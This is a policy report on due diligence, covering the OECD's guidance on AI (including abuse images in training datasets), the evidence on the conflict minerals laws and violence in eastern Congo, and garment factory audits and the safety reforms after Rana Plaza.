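Due diligence to protect the people in the pictures can also conflict with protecting the workers who sort them. Johnston notes that if a law treated exposure to disturbing material as a violation of workers' rights, companies might stop having people sort it, and more harmful text and images could then get through. Hash matching reduces this problem for known images, but somebody still has to check what a classifier flags.

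### The OECD's guidance on AI

The OECD released its own guidance on this subject at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* applies the organisation's usual six steps to AI. It is voluntary and intended for multinational enterprises, but it defines these loosely and has no size threshold. Small companies should do what they can afford, preferably by sharing the work. The guidance sorts companies by activity:

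- Group 1 supplies inputs, including data, labelling, code, money, computing power and chips. The list expressly includes "dataset creation and curation".
- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, releases and operates AI systems.
- Group 3 uses AI in its business, as a bank or a manufacturer might.

A company can belong to more than one group. LAION's work falls in Group 1, and Common Crawl's presumably does too.

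Most of the practical examples are for Group 2. The OECD advises developers to review the quality of their data, clean it, monitor any pre-trained models they build on, and prevent harm linked to how they collect and process data. It also recommends recording where data came from, which would have let Amazon include the addresses missing from its reports to NCMEC. But the examples on sourcing and training don't mention CSAM or hash matching, so developers will need other guidance on how to screen images.

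The OECD gives data suppliers less help. Its examples specific to Group 1 advise finding out which developers they supply and what those developers are building, and questioning any whose work seems risky. This is good advice for an investor or a chip maker, but it is hard for Common Crawl to follow because anyone can download its archive. The OECD also expects suppliers to deal with harm caused by their own products, which would include a dataset full of illegal links, but it gives hardly any examples of how to do so.

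The guidance uses invented companies to show when a company causes a harm, contributes to it or is only linked to it. Company V trains a model on scraped pages and its users' private data, doesn't properly tell the users, and lets their data leak into the model's output. Company V causes the harm to their privacy. Company Y buys a set of medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer from labelling graphic pictures. Company Y is only linked to their suffering, but may begin to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing.

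Under the OECD's definitions, a developer that downloads an illegal abuse image while using a free dataset probably causes harm itself. The curator whose list led the developer to the image probably contributes to that harm, because contributing includes facilitating harm by someone else, provided the contribution is more than trivial. The curator's mistake would not excuse the developer, since the OECD says that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others".

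The lack of a contract is less of an obstacle under the OECD's guidance than under the EU directive. The OECD extends due diligence to a company's "business relationships". The UN Guiding Principles, with which the OECD aligns its guidance, use that term for any entity directly linked to a company's products, and the curator of a free dataset fits that description.

The OECD also recommends concentrating on control points, and suggests chip makers, foundation models (large models on which others build) and very large online platforms. It generally expects a control point to be subject to regulation and audits, now or soon. Common Crawl isn't, so a developer that relied on this description might overlook it, even though a large share of language models depend on its data.

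Anyone can complain about a company to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government runs to promote the OECD's standards. The office can offer mediation, must publish a final statement and may make recommendations, but it is not a court and depends on the company's cooperation. The person who found their medical records through LAION-5B could file a complaint against a large developer that had used the list. The office might reject a complaint against LAION itself at the start if it decided that a volunteer group was not a multinational enterprise.

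In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), Australia's contact point (AusNCP) calls the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive of its kind. OECD Watch, which coordinates campaign groups that follow the OECD's work, was disappointed by it after two years of lobbying. The group welcomes the use of all six steps and the emphasis on consulting the people affected. But it objects that the guidance doesn't set out the wide range of harms from AI with examples, doesn't directly address repressive governments' use of AI, and mentions only indirectly the weaknesses of other AI standards on consultation and remedies for victims.

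The OECD says it left out a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. That is a fair reason to omit a complete list, but it doesn't explain the lack of detail about familiar problems. The presence of abuse images in training data, for example, had been publicly known for more than two years when the guidance came out. The OECD planned to follow the guidance with online examples for particular risks and users, and OECD Watch intends to press it to cover the most serious risks first.

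## What the laws on conflict minerals achieved

Some companies changed what they bought soon after Congress passed section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Companies have reported on their minerals under the law since 2014, and they now know somewhat more about their metal. The law may have helped to push armed groups away from some mines, but those groups had other ways to raise money, and life near the mines probably got worse for several years. Each of these results needs its own evidence, because tracing a manufacturer's tin doesn't necessarily reduce a militia's income, and a militia that loses income may still harm people nearby. The EU's regulation has bound importers only since 2021, so there is much less evidence about its effects.

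### What companies learned about their metal

About four in five companies could not say whether their products contained conflict minerals when they first had to investigate (Kim and Davis, 2017, *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals*). *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Kim and Davis, 2016) examined why some companies can vouch for their supply chains and others cannot. It analysed every report from 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year, and compared the companies' complexity, public profile and leverage over suppliers (Journalist's Resource, 2016, *Conflict Minerals*). *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (Sarfaty, 2015) found that only about 7% of companies described strong due diligence in their 2014 reports.

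The 80% figure may understate how much companies could have found out. After the appeals court's ruling in April 2014, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule, told companies that they need not label their products. Only a company that chose to call a product "DRC conflict free" needed an independent audit, so companies that said they did not know whether their products qualified avoided that expense.

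The latest detailed figures are in *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last review that Congress required from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO randomly sampled 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. It estimated that 63% of companies had a preliminary idea of where their minerals came from after a first inquiry, up from 49% in 2015. GAO calls the rise statistically significant. But its estimate for 2022 was only 51%, and each figure could be off by up to ten percentage points, so the improvement is less certain than a comparison of 2015 with 2023 suggests.

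Nearly all the companies then investigated further, and 62% of those reported that they still could not tell whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. Another third concluded that the minerals may have come from there. Only 15% said they could determine whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those companies reported that the minerals had not. Seven of the 1,017 companies filed an independent audit. The reports contain hardly any sign that armed groups still profit from the trade.

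The companies are not entirely to blame. GAO estimates that 95% of them surveyed their suppliers, but 42% of the companies that did so did not get answers from every supplier. Some suppliers also send information about everything they sell, not just what the customer bought. Apple alone worked with at least 200 suppliers and 242 smelters and refineries, according to Kim and Davis.

Smelters know more about their ore, but they treat its origin as a commercial secret. Some audit programmes therefore publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they have checked. A phone maker can learn from such a programme that a smelter passed its audit, but not whether the smelter uses Congolese ore.

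Section 1502 led companies to routinely ask suppliers where their minerals came from. In 2023 an estimated 79% of companies used data from smelter audits, and 42 also reported on cobalt, which the rule does not cover. These gains in knowledge are real but modest after a decade of reporting.

### How buyers left, and what it cost miners

Section 1502 allows companies to buy Congolese minerals, but many found it easier to avoid them than to trace them. They could buy elsewhere because Congo supplied only a tiny share of the world's tin, tungsten and gold and an estimated 15% of its coltan, the ore that contains tantalum. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) reports that two electronics coalitions, whose members included Apple, Dell, Microsoft and Nokia, stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals did not fund the conflict. It also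 reports that the Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying from the country.

By then the Congolese government had already intervened. In September 2010 President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining, which is done by hand with little machinery, in the provinces of North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. The official aim was to deal with conflict minerals. Some scholars believe the government mainly wanted control over unregistered miners, many of whom worked on land it had granted to industrial companies. The ban ended on March 10, 2011, and the electronics companies' boycott took effect on April 1.

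Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3Ts) fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Official figures can miss smuggling, but satellite images also show that forest clearance slowed around 3T mines and not around gold mines. Chinese buyers continued to buy the ore at a large discount. Buyers who joined the boycott avoided peaceful mines as well as nearby ones that paid militias, because they could not tell them apart from a distance and had no need to try.

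Artisanal miners had few other ways to earn a living. In a 2023 study summarised by GAO, the economist Jeffrey Bloem found that the number of workers at 3T mines fell by 42% to 51%. He used data from visits to mines by the International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute, from 2009 to 2017. IPIS cannot reach every mine, and some of the missing workers had probably moved to gold mines rather than stopped mining. Even so, hardly anyone disputes that the boycott caused hardship. According to Stoop and colleagues, supporters of the law accepted this hardship in order to weaken the militias.

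The law may also have increased infant deaths. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) compared infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with those elsewhere, before and after the law. It estimated that a baby's risk of dying more than doubled near the mines, and suggested that mothers could afford less health care. The size of the increase is uncertain because the villages had too few infant deaths for a precise estimate. Kabila's ban also put miners out of work in many of the same places at the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from the law's. But a large loss of income among people who were already very poor could plausibly have caused some of their children to die.

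### What armed groups earned

No reliable accounts of militias' income exist, so researchers track the presence of armed men at mines. GAO cites a survey by IPIS, whose teams visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between January 2021 and April 2023. Armed groups were present at 29% of the mines. If army units and criminal networks are included, armed men interfered at 35% of 3T mines and 55% of gold mines.

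The gap between 3T and gold mines fits what officials reported. In 2017 the US State Department credited tracing schemes with reducing armed groups' presence around 3T mines, but saw no similar improvement around gold. UN experts who monitor the conflict also found that armed groups had fewer opportunities at 3T mines where tracing had spread. The survey does not prove that tracing caused the gap. Armed groups have also left areas where industrial companies replaced artisanal miners, since those companies bring guards and get protection from the army.

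Gold is much harder to trace because a person can carry a valuable amount in a pocket and refiners can melt gold from many mines together. Legal exporters of artisanal gold also pay taxes, fees and transport costs, which the campaign group IMPACT put at 12% or 19% of the gold's value, depending on the province. UN experts reported in 2019 that smugglers took most artisanal gold out through neighbouring countries, usually towards Dubai. Much of it goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, whom section 1502 does not cover. The illicit trade is worth over a billion dollars a year.

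Armed groups can also replace lost mining income. After the boycott some traded in charcoal, cannabis and palm oil, and others tax households, crops and travellers. In 2022 UN experts estimated that M23, a rebel group, earned an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods on foot through one border crossing into Uganda. The boycott probably reduced militias' income from 3T mines while it lasted, but nobody has shown that it reduced their total income.

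### How tagging failed

Tracing schemes were supposed to let buyers return without paying militias. At an approved mine, an agent puts a numbered tag on each sack of ore. Traders and exporters record the tag, and the smelter uses it to confirm which mine the sack came from. But the tag identifies only the sack, so anyone who can get hold of tags can attach them to sacks of ore from a different mine.

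Trade associations for tin and tantalum run ITSCI, the most widely used scheme. In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that ITSCI had let ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, enter the trade with tags from approved mines in North Kivu and South Kivu. UN experts have also found smugglers using tracing documents to pass off illicit ore as legal. ITSCI denied helping people to misuse its system.

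Tagging schemes do uncover some abuses. One organisation that works in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi told GAO that it had recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 as highly serious. In one case, a militia reportedly burnt down a mining police officer's house and kidnapped his wife and children to drive the police from a mine. An organisation determined to hide trouble would not collect such reports. But a list of known incidents does not show how much tagged ore came from the wrong mine.

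The system broke down most seriously around Rubaya, a group of mines in North Kivu that produces a substantial share of the world's coltan. In December 2023 UN experts reported that due diligence in the surrounding territory had collapsed. By June 2024 they had found that M23 and other armed groups controlled the mineral trade there, and that smugglers were taking some of the ore to Rwanda. At the end of 2024 they estimated that M23 was making at least $800,000 a month from taxing Rubaya's coltan, about 30 times what it had been making at the border crossing.

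Rwanda's tantalum exports rose by 50% in 2023. Rwanda has its own mines, so the rise alone does not prove smuggling. Its government denies supporting M23, but UN experts concluded that the Rwandan army was supporting the group. In May 2024 an industry association warned the smelters in its audit programme about ore from Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and reminded them that international guidelines call for ending purchases that might support armed groups.

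A 2020 study, which GAO also describes, compared communities near 3T mines with and without tagging schemes. Households in communities with the schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers and more visits from state mining agents, but they did not report feeling more secure. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the study cannot establish that tagging caused these results.

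### Whether violence rose or fell

Most studies of violence compare territories where the law should have mattered most with territories where it should have mattered less. They estimate its effect as:

(change in violence in the more affected territories) − (change in the other territories)

This removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national election. It works only if violence in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the law.

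Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, made this comparison using 659 mines and records of violence from 2004 to 2012. They estimated that the law increased the probability of looting by at least 143%, and found that battles shifted towards gold-mining areas. They argue that a militia that taxes a mine for years has a reason to let the miners keep working. When the 3Ts stopped selling, militias either robbed villagers or fought over gold. The main doubt is whether results from two years and from the mines easiest for researchers to reach apply more widely.

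Stoop and colleagues therefore repeated the work with 2,282 mines and extended it to 2015. They recorded whether a battle, looting or an attack on civilians occurred each month in each of 70 territories, 27 of which they counted as affected. Over the longer period, the increases were concentrated in gold-mining areas. Every ten gold mines in an affected territory added 1.2 percentage points to the monthly chance of a battle. The average affected territory had 46.8 gold mines, so its chance rose by about 5.6 points from 12.7% before the law, an increase of 44%. By the same calculation, the chance of looting rose by 51% and that of violence against civilians by 28%.

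Looting appeared to fall slightly in territories with more 3T mines, although the evidence was weak. Stoop and colleagues caution that artisanal miners had also moved away. Looting may therefore have fallen because there were fewer people to rob, with each of them in as much danger as before.

Bloem's study of the wider Great Lakes region found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo through 2016. GAO compared each of eight neighbouring countries with an artificial country built from data on other poor countries, and found no change in violence that it could attribute to the law.

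In the longest study, *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) tracked violence in eastern Congo from July 2004 to December 2022. They found no general change in the likelihood of violence. In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, however, violent incidents became 69% more likely and battles 102% more likely. They found no measurable effect around 3T mines. The main difficulty with such a long period is that many other things happened in eastern Congo in the 12 years after Congress passed the law.

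In a more favourable result, Bok Baik and colleagues found in 2024 that once companies had to report, the average number of conflicts in mining regions of Congo and its neighbours fell by about 35% relative to other regions. Conflict became less likely around 3T mines but more likely around gold mines. The main doubt about the study concerns its starting point.

| Study | Years | When the law's effect begins | Main result |
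|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | July 2010 | More looting; battles shift towards gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | July 2010 | More violence around gold mines; perhaps less looting around 3T mines |
| Bloem | Up to 2016 | July 2010 | Conflict in Congo roughly doubles |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 2014 | Less conflict on average and around 3T mines; more around gold mines |
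| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | More violence around gold mines; no clear effect around 3T mines |

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of starting date explains much of the disagreement. Baik and colleagues compared the years after companies began to report, in 2014, with the years just before, which included Kabila's ban and the boycott. Rockmore and colleagues object that this compares two periods under the law. In their data, violence in the affected territories diverged from violence elsewhere after July 2010, with no visible jump in 2014.

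Both results could be right. If a mining area had 100 violent incidents a year before the law and 200 during the boycott, a 35% fall would leave 130, fewer than during the boycott but still more than before the law. The real figures measure different things and cannot be combined this simply, but the example shows why a decline after 2014 does not make the law a success overall.

The SEC defends the later date. In comments that GAO printed with its review, the SEC pointed out that reports cannot have caused violence before anyone filed them, and it wanted GAO to attribute the earlier effects to Congress's statute rather than to the SEC's rule. This distinction matters far more to the SEC than to a miner who lost a buyer in 2011 because companies were preparing for the rule.

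The effects of Kabila's ban are harder to separate out, because 22 of the 27 territories that Stoop and colleagues counted as affected were in the three provinces it covered. Their method therefore largely measures the ban and the American law together. Parker and Vadheim acknowledged this in a 2014 draft, which presented both as policies that could backfire. But the ban lasted only six months and applied to gold as well as the 3Ts. The boycott better explains a lasting shift of violence towards gold, since buyers mostly withdrew from the 3Ts.

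Later events also complicate the comparison. According to GAO, the number of battles in eastern Congo rose from 338 in 2014 to 1,450 in 2021. Experts attribute the rise partly to shifting alliances and to two armed groups, CODECO and the Allied Democratic Forces. M23 returned in November 2021. If such groups fought mainly in the affected territories, the method would wrongly attribute their violence to the law. The price of gold also more than tripled between 2004 and 2015, which gave militias another reason to fight over it. The studies adjust for prices, though perhaps imperfectly.

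The sources of data on violence have also changed. A new monitoring project, the Kivu Security Tracker, supplied 6% of the recorded incidents in eastern Congo in 2017 and 38% in 2018. Rockmore and colleagues got similar results around gold mines when they left out incidents that only the tracker had reported. Baik and colleagues used data up to 2019, so the extra reports could have distorted their results. If the tracker mainly added incidents in mining areas, it would have made the decline they found look smaller.

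The studies that found more violence are also not fully independent of one another. Parker and Vadheim, Stoop and colleagues, GAO, and Rockmore and colleagues all used much the same method, the same source for mines and nearly the same list of affected territories. GAO's review and the working paper by Rockmore and colleagues also cover the same period and share several charts, but they contradict each other on one point. GAO reports reduced violence in affected territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines, while the working paper reports a higher probability of violence in both groups. Until someone resolves this contradiction, neither result is a good basis for claims about the 3Ts.

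The finding about gold is better supported, because even Baik and colleagues found more conflict around gold mines. The boycott years were probably also worse than the years before them. It is uncertain whether violence around 3T mines later fell below its level before the law.

### The EU regulation

None of these studies measures the EU regulation's effect. Four end by 2019, before the regulation began to bind importers in January 2021, and Rockmore and colleagues cover only two years of it. M23 resumed its rebellion ten months after the regulation took effect, and American companies were already asking the same smelters about their ore. The European Commission must review the regulation every three years, including its effects in mining areas, and any such review has to separate those effects from the effects of the rebellion and the American companies' inquiries.

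The EU regulation reaches firms closer to the mines than section 1502 does. But it can do little about gold that goes from Congo to Dubai and never enters the EU, and an importer who relies on a false tag will record a false origin. The regulation also applies to conflict areas anywhere, so European buyers have less to gain by abandoning central Africa alone. That should make another regional boycott less likely, though importers could still avoid every risky country.

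### The American rule today

Section 1502 remains in force. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* explains that companies still had to report this year on their inquiries into where their minerals came from. The SEC staff's 2017 promise not to recommend action against companies that leave out the fuller investigation still stands. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?* notes that most companies have continued to file the full report anyway.

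The rule's opponents now use the evidence against it. A repeal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7085* (2026), reached the House calendar in March 2026, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. In June the House Financial Services Committee (2026) told President Trump that the rule had helped drive American and allied firms out of the region and had ceded influence to China. The 2011 boycott supports the first claim. But abolishing the reports may not bring the firms back, since the war is also a strong reason to stay away.

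NAM, the American manufacturers' association, has asked the administration to consider ending the rule under a clause in section 1502, or to support repeal. It argues that the law has failed to stem the violence. But the clause lets the President end the rule only after certifying that armed groups no longer take part in and benefit from the mineral trade. The President could not honestly certify this as long as M23 taxes Rubaya's ore. The President could more easily suspend the requirements for up to two years by telling the SEC that a waiver is in the interest of national security.

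## What due diligence achieved in garment factories

Many clothing brands have sent inspectors to their suppliers since the 1990s, and several have let researchers study the results factory by factory. The evidence suggests that ordinary private audits changed little for workers. The clearest improvements came in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. Large groups of buyers then arranged joint inspections and threatened to drop any factory that did not make repairs. Disclosure laws and import bans have changed what companies publish and where they buy, but there is much less evidence about how these measures affected garment workers and cotton pickers.

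### Private audits

In a private audit, an inspector visits a factory, usually for a day or two, to check whether it follows a brand's code of conduct on matters such as wages, hours and safety. The inspector tours the site, reads the records, talks to workers and lists the violations. The factory's main reason to fix them is that it might otherwise lose orders.

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) analysed audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Nike had invested heavily in monitoring, but the study found that monitoring alone had achieved only limited results. Conditions improved significantly where suppliers also received help with scheduling their work and raising their quality and efficiency. This makes sense, because a factory that plans badly has to catch up with overtime. But the suppliers that received this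 help may have been better run to begin with, so it may not explain all of the difference.

Sarosh Kuruvilla's team at Cornell University later obtained a much larger set of audits from companies that shared their data in confidence. The team's summary in The Conversation, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, covers 40,458 audits in 13 countries over seven years. About 45% relied on falsified or otherwise unreliable information. In China and India, which supplied 31,652 of the audits, the share was more than half, so in the other 11 countries it can't have been much above a quarter. The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. A brand that trusted them would therefore have rewarded some of the factories with the most violations to hide.

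The Cornell audits show little progress over time. Labor Solutions' *Are audits effective in reducing risks?* (2021), a technology company's summary of the research, reports that the average number of violations per audit hardly changed between 2011 and 2018. Conditions may still have improved if auditors got better at finding problems while factories were fixing them. *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, examined Chinese suppliers of two global companies. Harvard Business School's summary of the same title reports that fewer violations on pay and hours were not associated with a factory's audit score, the share of its output that the buyer took, or the length of their relationship. Foreign ownership and location mattered more.

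### Why auditors miss violations

Auditors may have reasons to be lenient, and factories have reasons to deceive them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) measured auditors' leniency using nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one of the world's largest auditing firms. They compared audits of the same supplier by different teams, adjusting for the year, the type of audit and the number of earlier visits. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

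- When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, the team reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid.
- When the team included someone who had audited the supplier before, it reported 4% fewer.
- All-female teams reported 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more.
- Each extra training course that the best-trained member had taken added 0.14 violations.

Auditors found only slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, and the difference could have been chance. Short and colleagues could not see the actual number of violations at each factory, but the firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not steer lenient auditors to better factories. Buyers chose who paid, and the choice was not random, so the result about payment is a little less secure.

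These biases are real, but a returning auditor paid by the supplier would still report about 5.7 violations instead of 6.5, a difference too small to explain why nearly half of the Cornell audits were unreliable. Deception by factories probably explains more. For *Hidden Harm* (2021), the campaign group Transparentem interviewed workers in several countries. At almost all the sites it investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said managers hid adolescent employees during audits or told them to stay away. In Malaysia, it found evidence that recruiters or employers had tried to conceal the illegal fees migrants had paid for their jobs. In *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, a review of Kuruvilla's book, Riles (2021) notes that China has an industry of audit coaches who help factories pass without meeting the code.

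Short visits make deception easier. An industry expert told Human Rights Watch that sending one person for a day gets "one-person-for-a-day level of results". In 2012 a fire in a Pakistani factory killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory weeks earlier under SA8000, a respected standard that forbids both.

Brands also duplicate one another's audits. *How Many Social Audits Are Enough* (2023), a survey of factories by the certification body WRAP, found that the typical factory had three to five audits a year and nearly always paid for them. In 2022, 76% of factories had at least one customer that insisted on its own audit. If brands accepted each other's results, the same money would buy fewer but longer inspections.

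Paying auditors differently can help much more than the 8% suggests, at least where they measure something physical. In an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. Because the experiment made several changes at once, the source of the fee may not have been the most important one.

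### The Bangladesh Accord and its American rival

Many brands already audited their Bangladeshi suppliers before Rana Plaza collapsed. In May 2013, after the collapse, a group of mostly European companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with trade unions, which could take a company to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. More than 200 companies eventually joined, covering about 1,600 factories and over two million workers.

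The companies paid for the Accord in proportion to their purchases, up to $500,000 a year each. Its engineers inspected every factory for structural, fire and electrical hazards, and it published the findings with a repair plan and regular updates. If a factory refused to make repairs, all the companies had to stop buying from it. In return, the companies promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for the Accord's five years, to broadly maintain their orders for the first two, and to agree terms with suppliers that made the repairs affordable.

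When the Accord's five years ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, by its own count. Most factories had missed their original deadlines. In 2016 the unions took two companies to arbitration for allegedly failing to get suppliers to make repairs on time. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million, so the companies' promises were enforceable.

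Despite the promise to make repairs affordable, factories paid for most of the work themselves while buyers kept pressing them for lower prices, according to *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020). Some factories raised workers' production targets to recover the money, and others closed.

Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration. They instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Target and Gap. Members committed themselves for five years, and a factory the Alliance suspended lost all of them as customers (Boudreau 2024, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*). The Alliance suspended 179 factories, a large number for a group with 600 to 700 suppliers. When it closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had completed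 93% of their repairs.

Neither repair rate measures injuries or deaths, and both come from the organisations responsible for the repairs. But an inspector can easily verify a widened staircase or a new fire door, and is harder to mislead about these than about working hours. The greater weakness was coverage, because the two schemes oversaw 60% to 70% of the industry, and one estimate that Bossavie and colleagues cite put unregistered subcontractors at 54% of all garment factories in 2015. Conditions are generally worse in those factories, which tend to be small and crowded into buildings that, like Rana Plaza, were not designed for industry.

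The Accord's independence has also weakened. In 2020 it handed its inspections to a Bangladeshi organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which factory owners share control with brands and unions.

### Wages and conditions after Rana Plaza

Safer buildings would be a poor bargain for workers if factories cut their pay to cover the cost. To find out, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in the published version of the same study, used six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour force survey. Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*, describes the method. The survey rounds ran from 2003 to 2016, and the study compared garment workers with workers in other manufacturing, before and after the collapse. It made this comparison in the four districts that produce most garment exports (Dhaka, Gazipur, Narayanganj and Chittagong) and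 again in the rest of the country, where foreign buyers had much less influence. The estimated effect is

(change for garment workers − change for other workers) in the export districts − (the same difference) elsewhere

This adds a second comparison to the method that the studies of violence in Congo used, so it also removes the effects of anything that happened to garment workers nationwide. Something else that happened only to export garment workers could still distort the result.

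Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, enough to move an average job to about the 79th percentile if jobs followed a bell curve. The measure combined sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries, dangerous work and harassment, so it covered much more than building safety. Wages rose by about 10% relative to the comparison groups.

Nagashima suggests that pay and conditions could both rise because garment factories had enough power over their workers to have been paying them less than a competitive wage. Economists might have expected wages to fall as conditions improved, because employers in a competitive market have to pay more for unpleasant jobs.

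The wage result depends heavily on the comparison group. In the 2020 version, Bossavie and colleagues compared garment workers with a blend of other industries whose earlier trends had matched theirs, but did not compare districts. Conditions still improved, by 0.45 standard deviations, but women's wages rose at first and by 2016 were about 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. Heath (2024), one of the three economists, now cites the later finding that the reforms raised both wages and conditions. Comparing districts as well as industries is the stronger method. However, the improvement in conditions deserves more confidence, because it appeared in both analyses of the same survey, while the results for women's pay were opposite.

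The improvements cannot all be attributed to inspections either. In December 2013, after workers protested, Bangladesh raised the minimum wage for the least skilled garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month, an increase of 77%. The study estimates the combined effect of that increase, the two inspection schemes and brands' greater reluctance to use subcontractors.

The Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects that the reaction to Rana Plaza may have slowed Bangladesh's economic development, which it considers the real source of better pay and safer factories. Some factories closed, but Bossavie and colleagues found no noticeable fall in total garment employment, which suggests that much of the work moved to other factories.

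### Boudreau's trial of safety committees

Laura Boudreau's study is the strongest evidence on the effects of enforcement by buyers, because she chose at random which factories faced it first. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers, that would meet and assess risks every quarter. Owners resisted the committees, which they saw as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce the rule. The Alliance decided to enforce it on its members' suppliers.

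The Alliance introduced all its programmes in stages, so nobody at a factory would find it odd to start early or late. Boudreau randomly picked half of each batch of eligible factories to start immediately. Between 2017 and 2018, this put 41 factories in the programme and left 43 waiting, with nearly 92,000 workers in all. Four members of each committee in the programme received two days of training. The committee then wrote an action plan and, for six months, sent the Alliance evidence of each required activity within a few days of completing it. Factories that repeatedly failed to do so risked suspension.

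Researchers visited each factory before the programme began and again about five and ten months later. They interviewed 20 randomly chosen workers each time, and on the later visits a trained assessor checked the production floor.

| Outcome | After about five months | After about ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations | Still up about 0.22 |
| Safety indicators | Up 0.16 | Up 0.08, which could be chance |
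| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | Down 0.14 | Slightly up, which could be chance |
| Daily visits to the factory clinic | Down 15% to 16%, on weaker evidence | No clear change |
| Wages, employment and productivity | No clear change | No clear change |

At the five-month visit, 56% of committees in the programme had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15% of other committees. Workers in the programme's factories were somewhat more likely to be using machine guards and protective equipment. But the committees did not speed up building repairs, probably because the remaining repairs were expensive and a quarter of the factories had nearly finished.

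Officially recorded injuries rose by 25% in the short run, but the increase was entirely in minor injuries and could easily be due to chance. Boudreau had predicted that stronger committees might make people more willing to report accidents. A buyer that judged factories by their injury records alone could therefore penalise those that had started reporting accidents more fully.

The benefits went mainly to factories that were already well managed. Boudreau judged management by how often managers met workers to discuss production. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and by 0.08 in the worse-managed half. The gap in safety was similar, although the trial was too small to confirm it. In the worse-managed half, job satisfaction and well-being fell by 0.27 standard deviations in the short run, perhaps because workers saw a committee set up and then found that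 managers would not listen to it.

The trial tested only one part of the Alliance's work. Factories in both groups already had committees, at least on paper, and remained subject to the Alliance's building inspections, so the results measure the benefit of enforcing one more rule. No worker died in any of the factories during the study, so the trial could not measure the effect on deaths. Four factories dropped out, three of them because the Alliance suspended them. The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to review or block the paper.

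The researchers' visits also exposed a flaw in the Alliance's monitoring. At 13 of the 36 factories that had started the programme on time, its records wrongly showed that the committee had assessed risks. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. This happened even though the factories were under unusually close supervision and risked losing 29 customers.

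### Disclosure and due diligence laws

Britain's Modern Slavery Act requires far less of companies than the Accord did, and many have not met even those requirements. An independent review for the British government in 2019 cited an estimate that 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates company reporting, looked at 100 listed companies and found that about one in ten had published no modern slavery statement. Only around a third of the published statements were clear and easy to read. When the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reviewed the Act's first five years in 2021, no company had faced a court order for failing to report.

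A company can also comply fully with reporting requirements while nearby suppliers break the law. The online clothing retailer Boohoo published the required statements. In 2020, after press reports about factories in Leicester, England, that made its clothes, it commissioned a review by the barrister Alison Levitt, who found the allegations of underpayment and poor conditions substantially true. The factories were a short drive from some of Boohoo's offices, so the company should not have needed a law about distant supply chains to find them.

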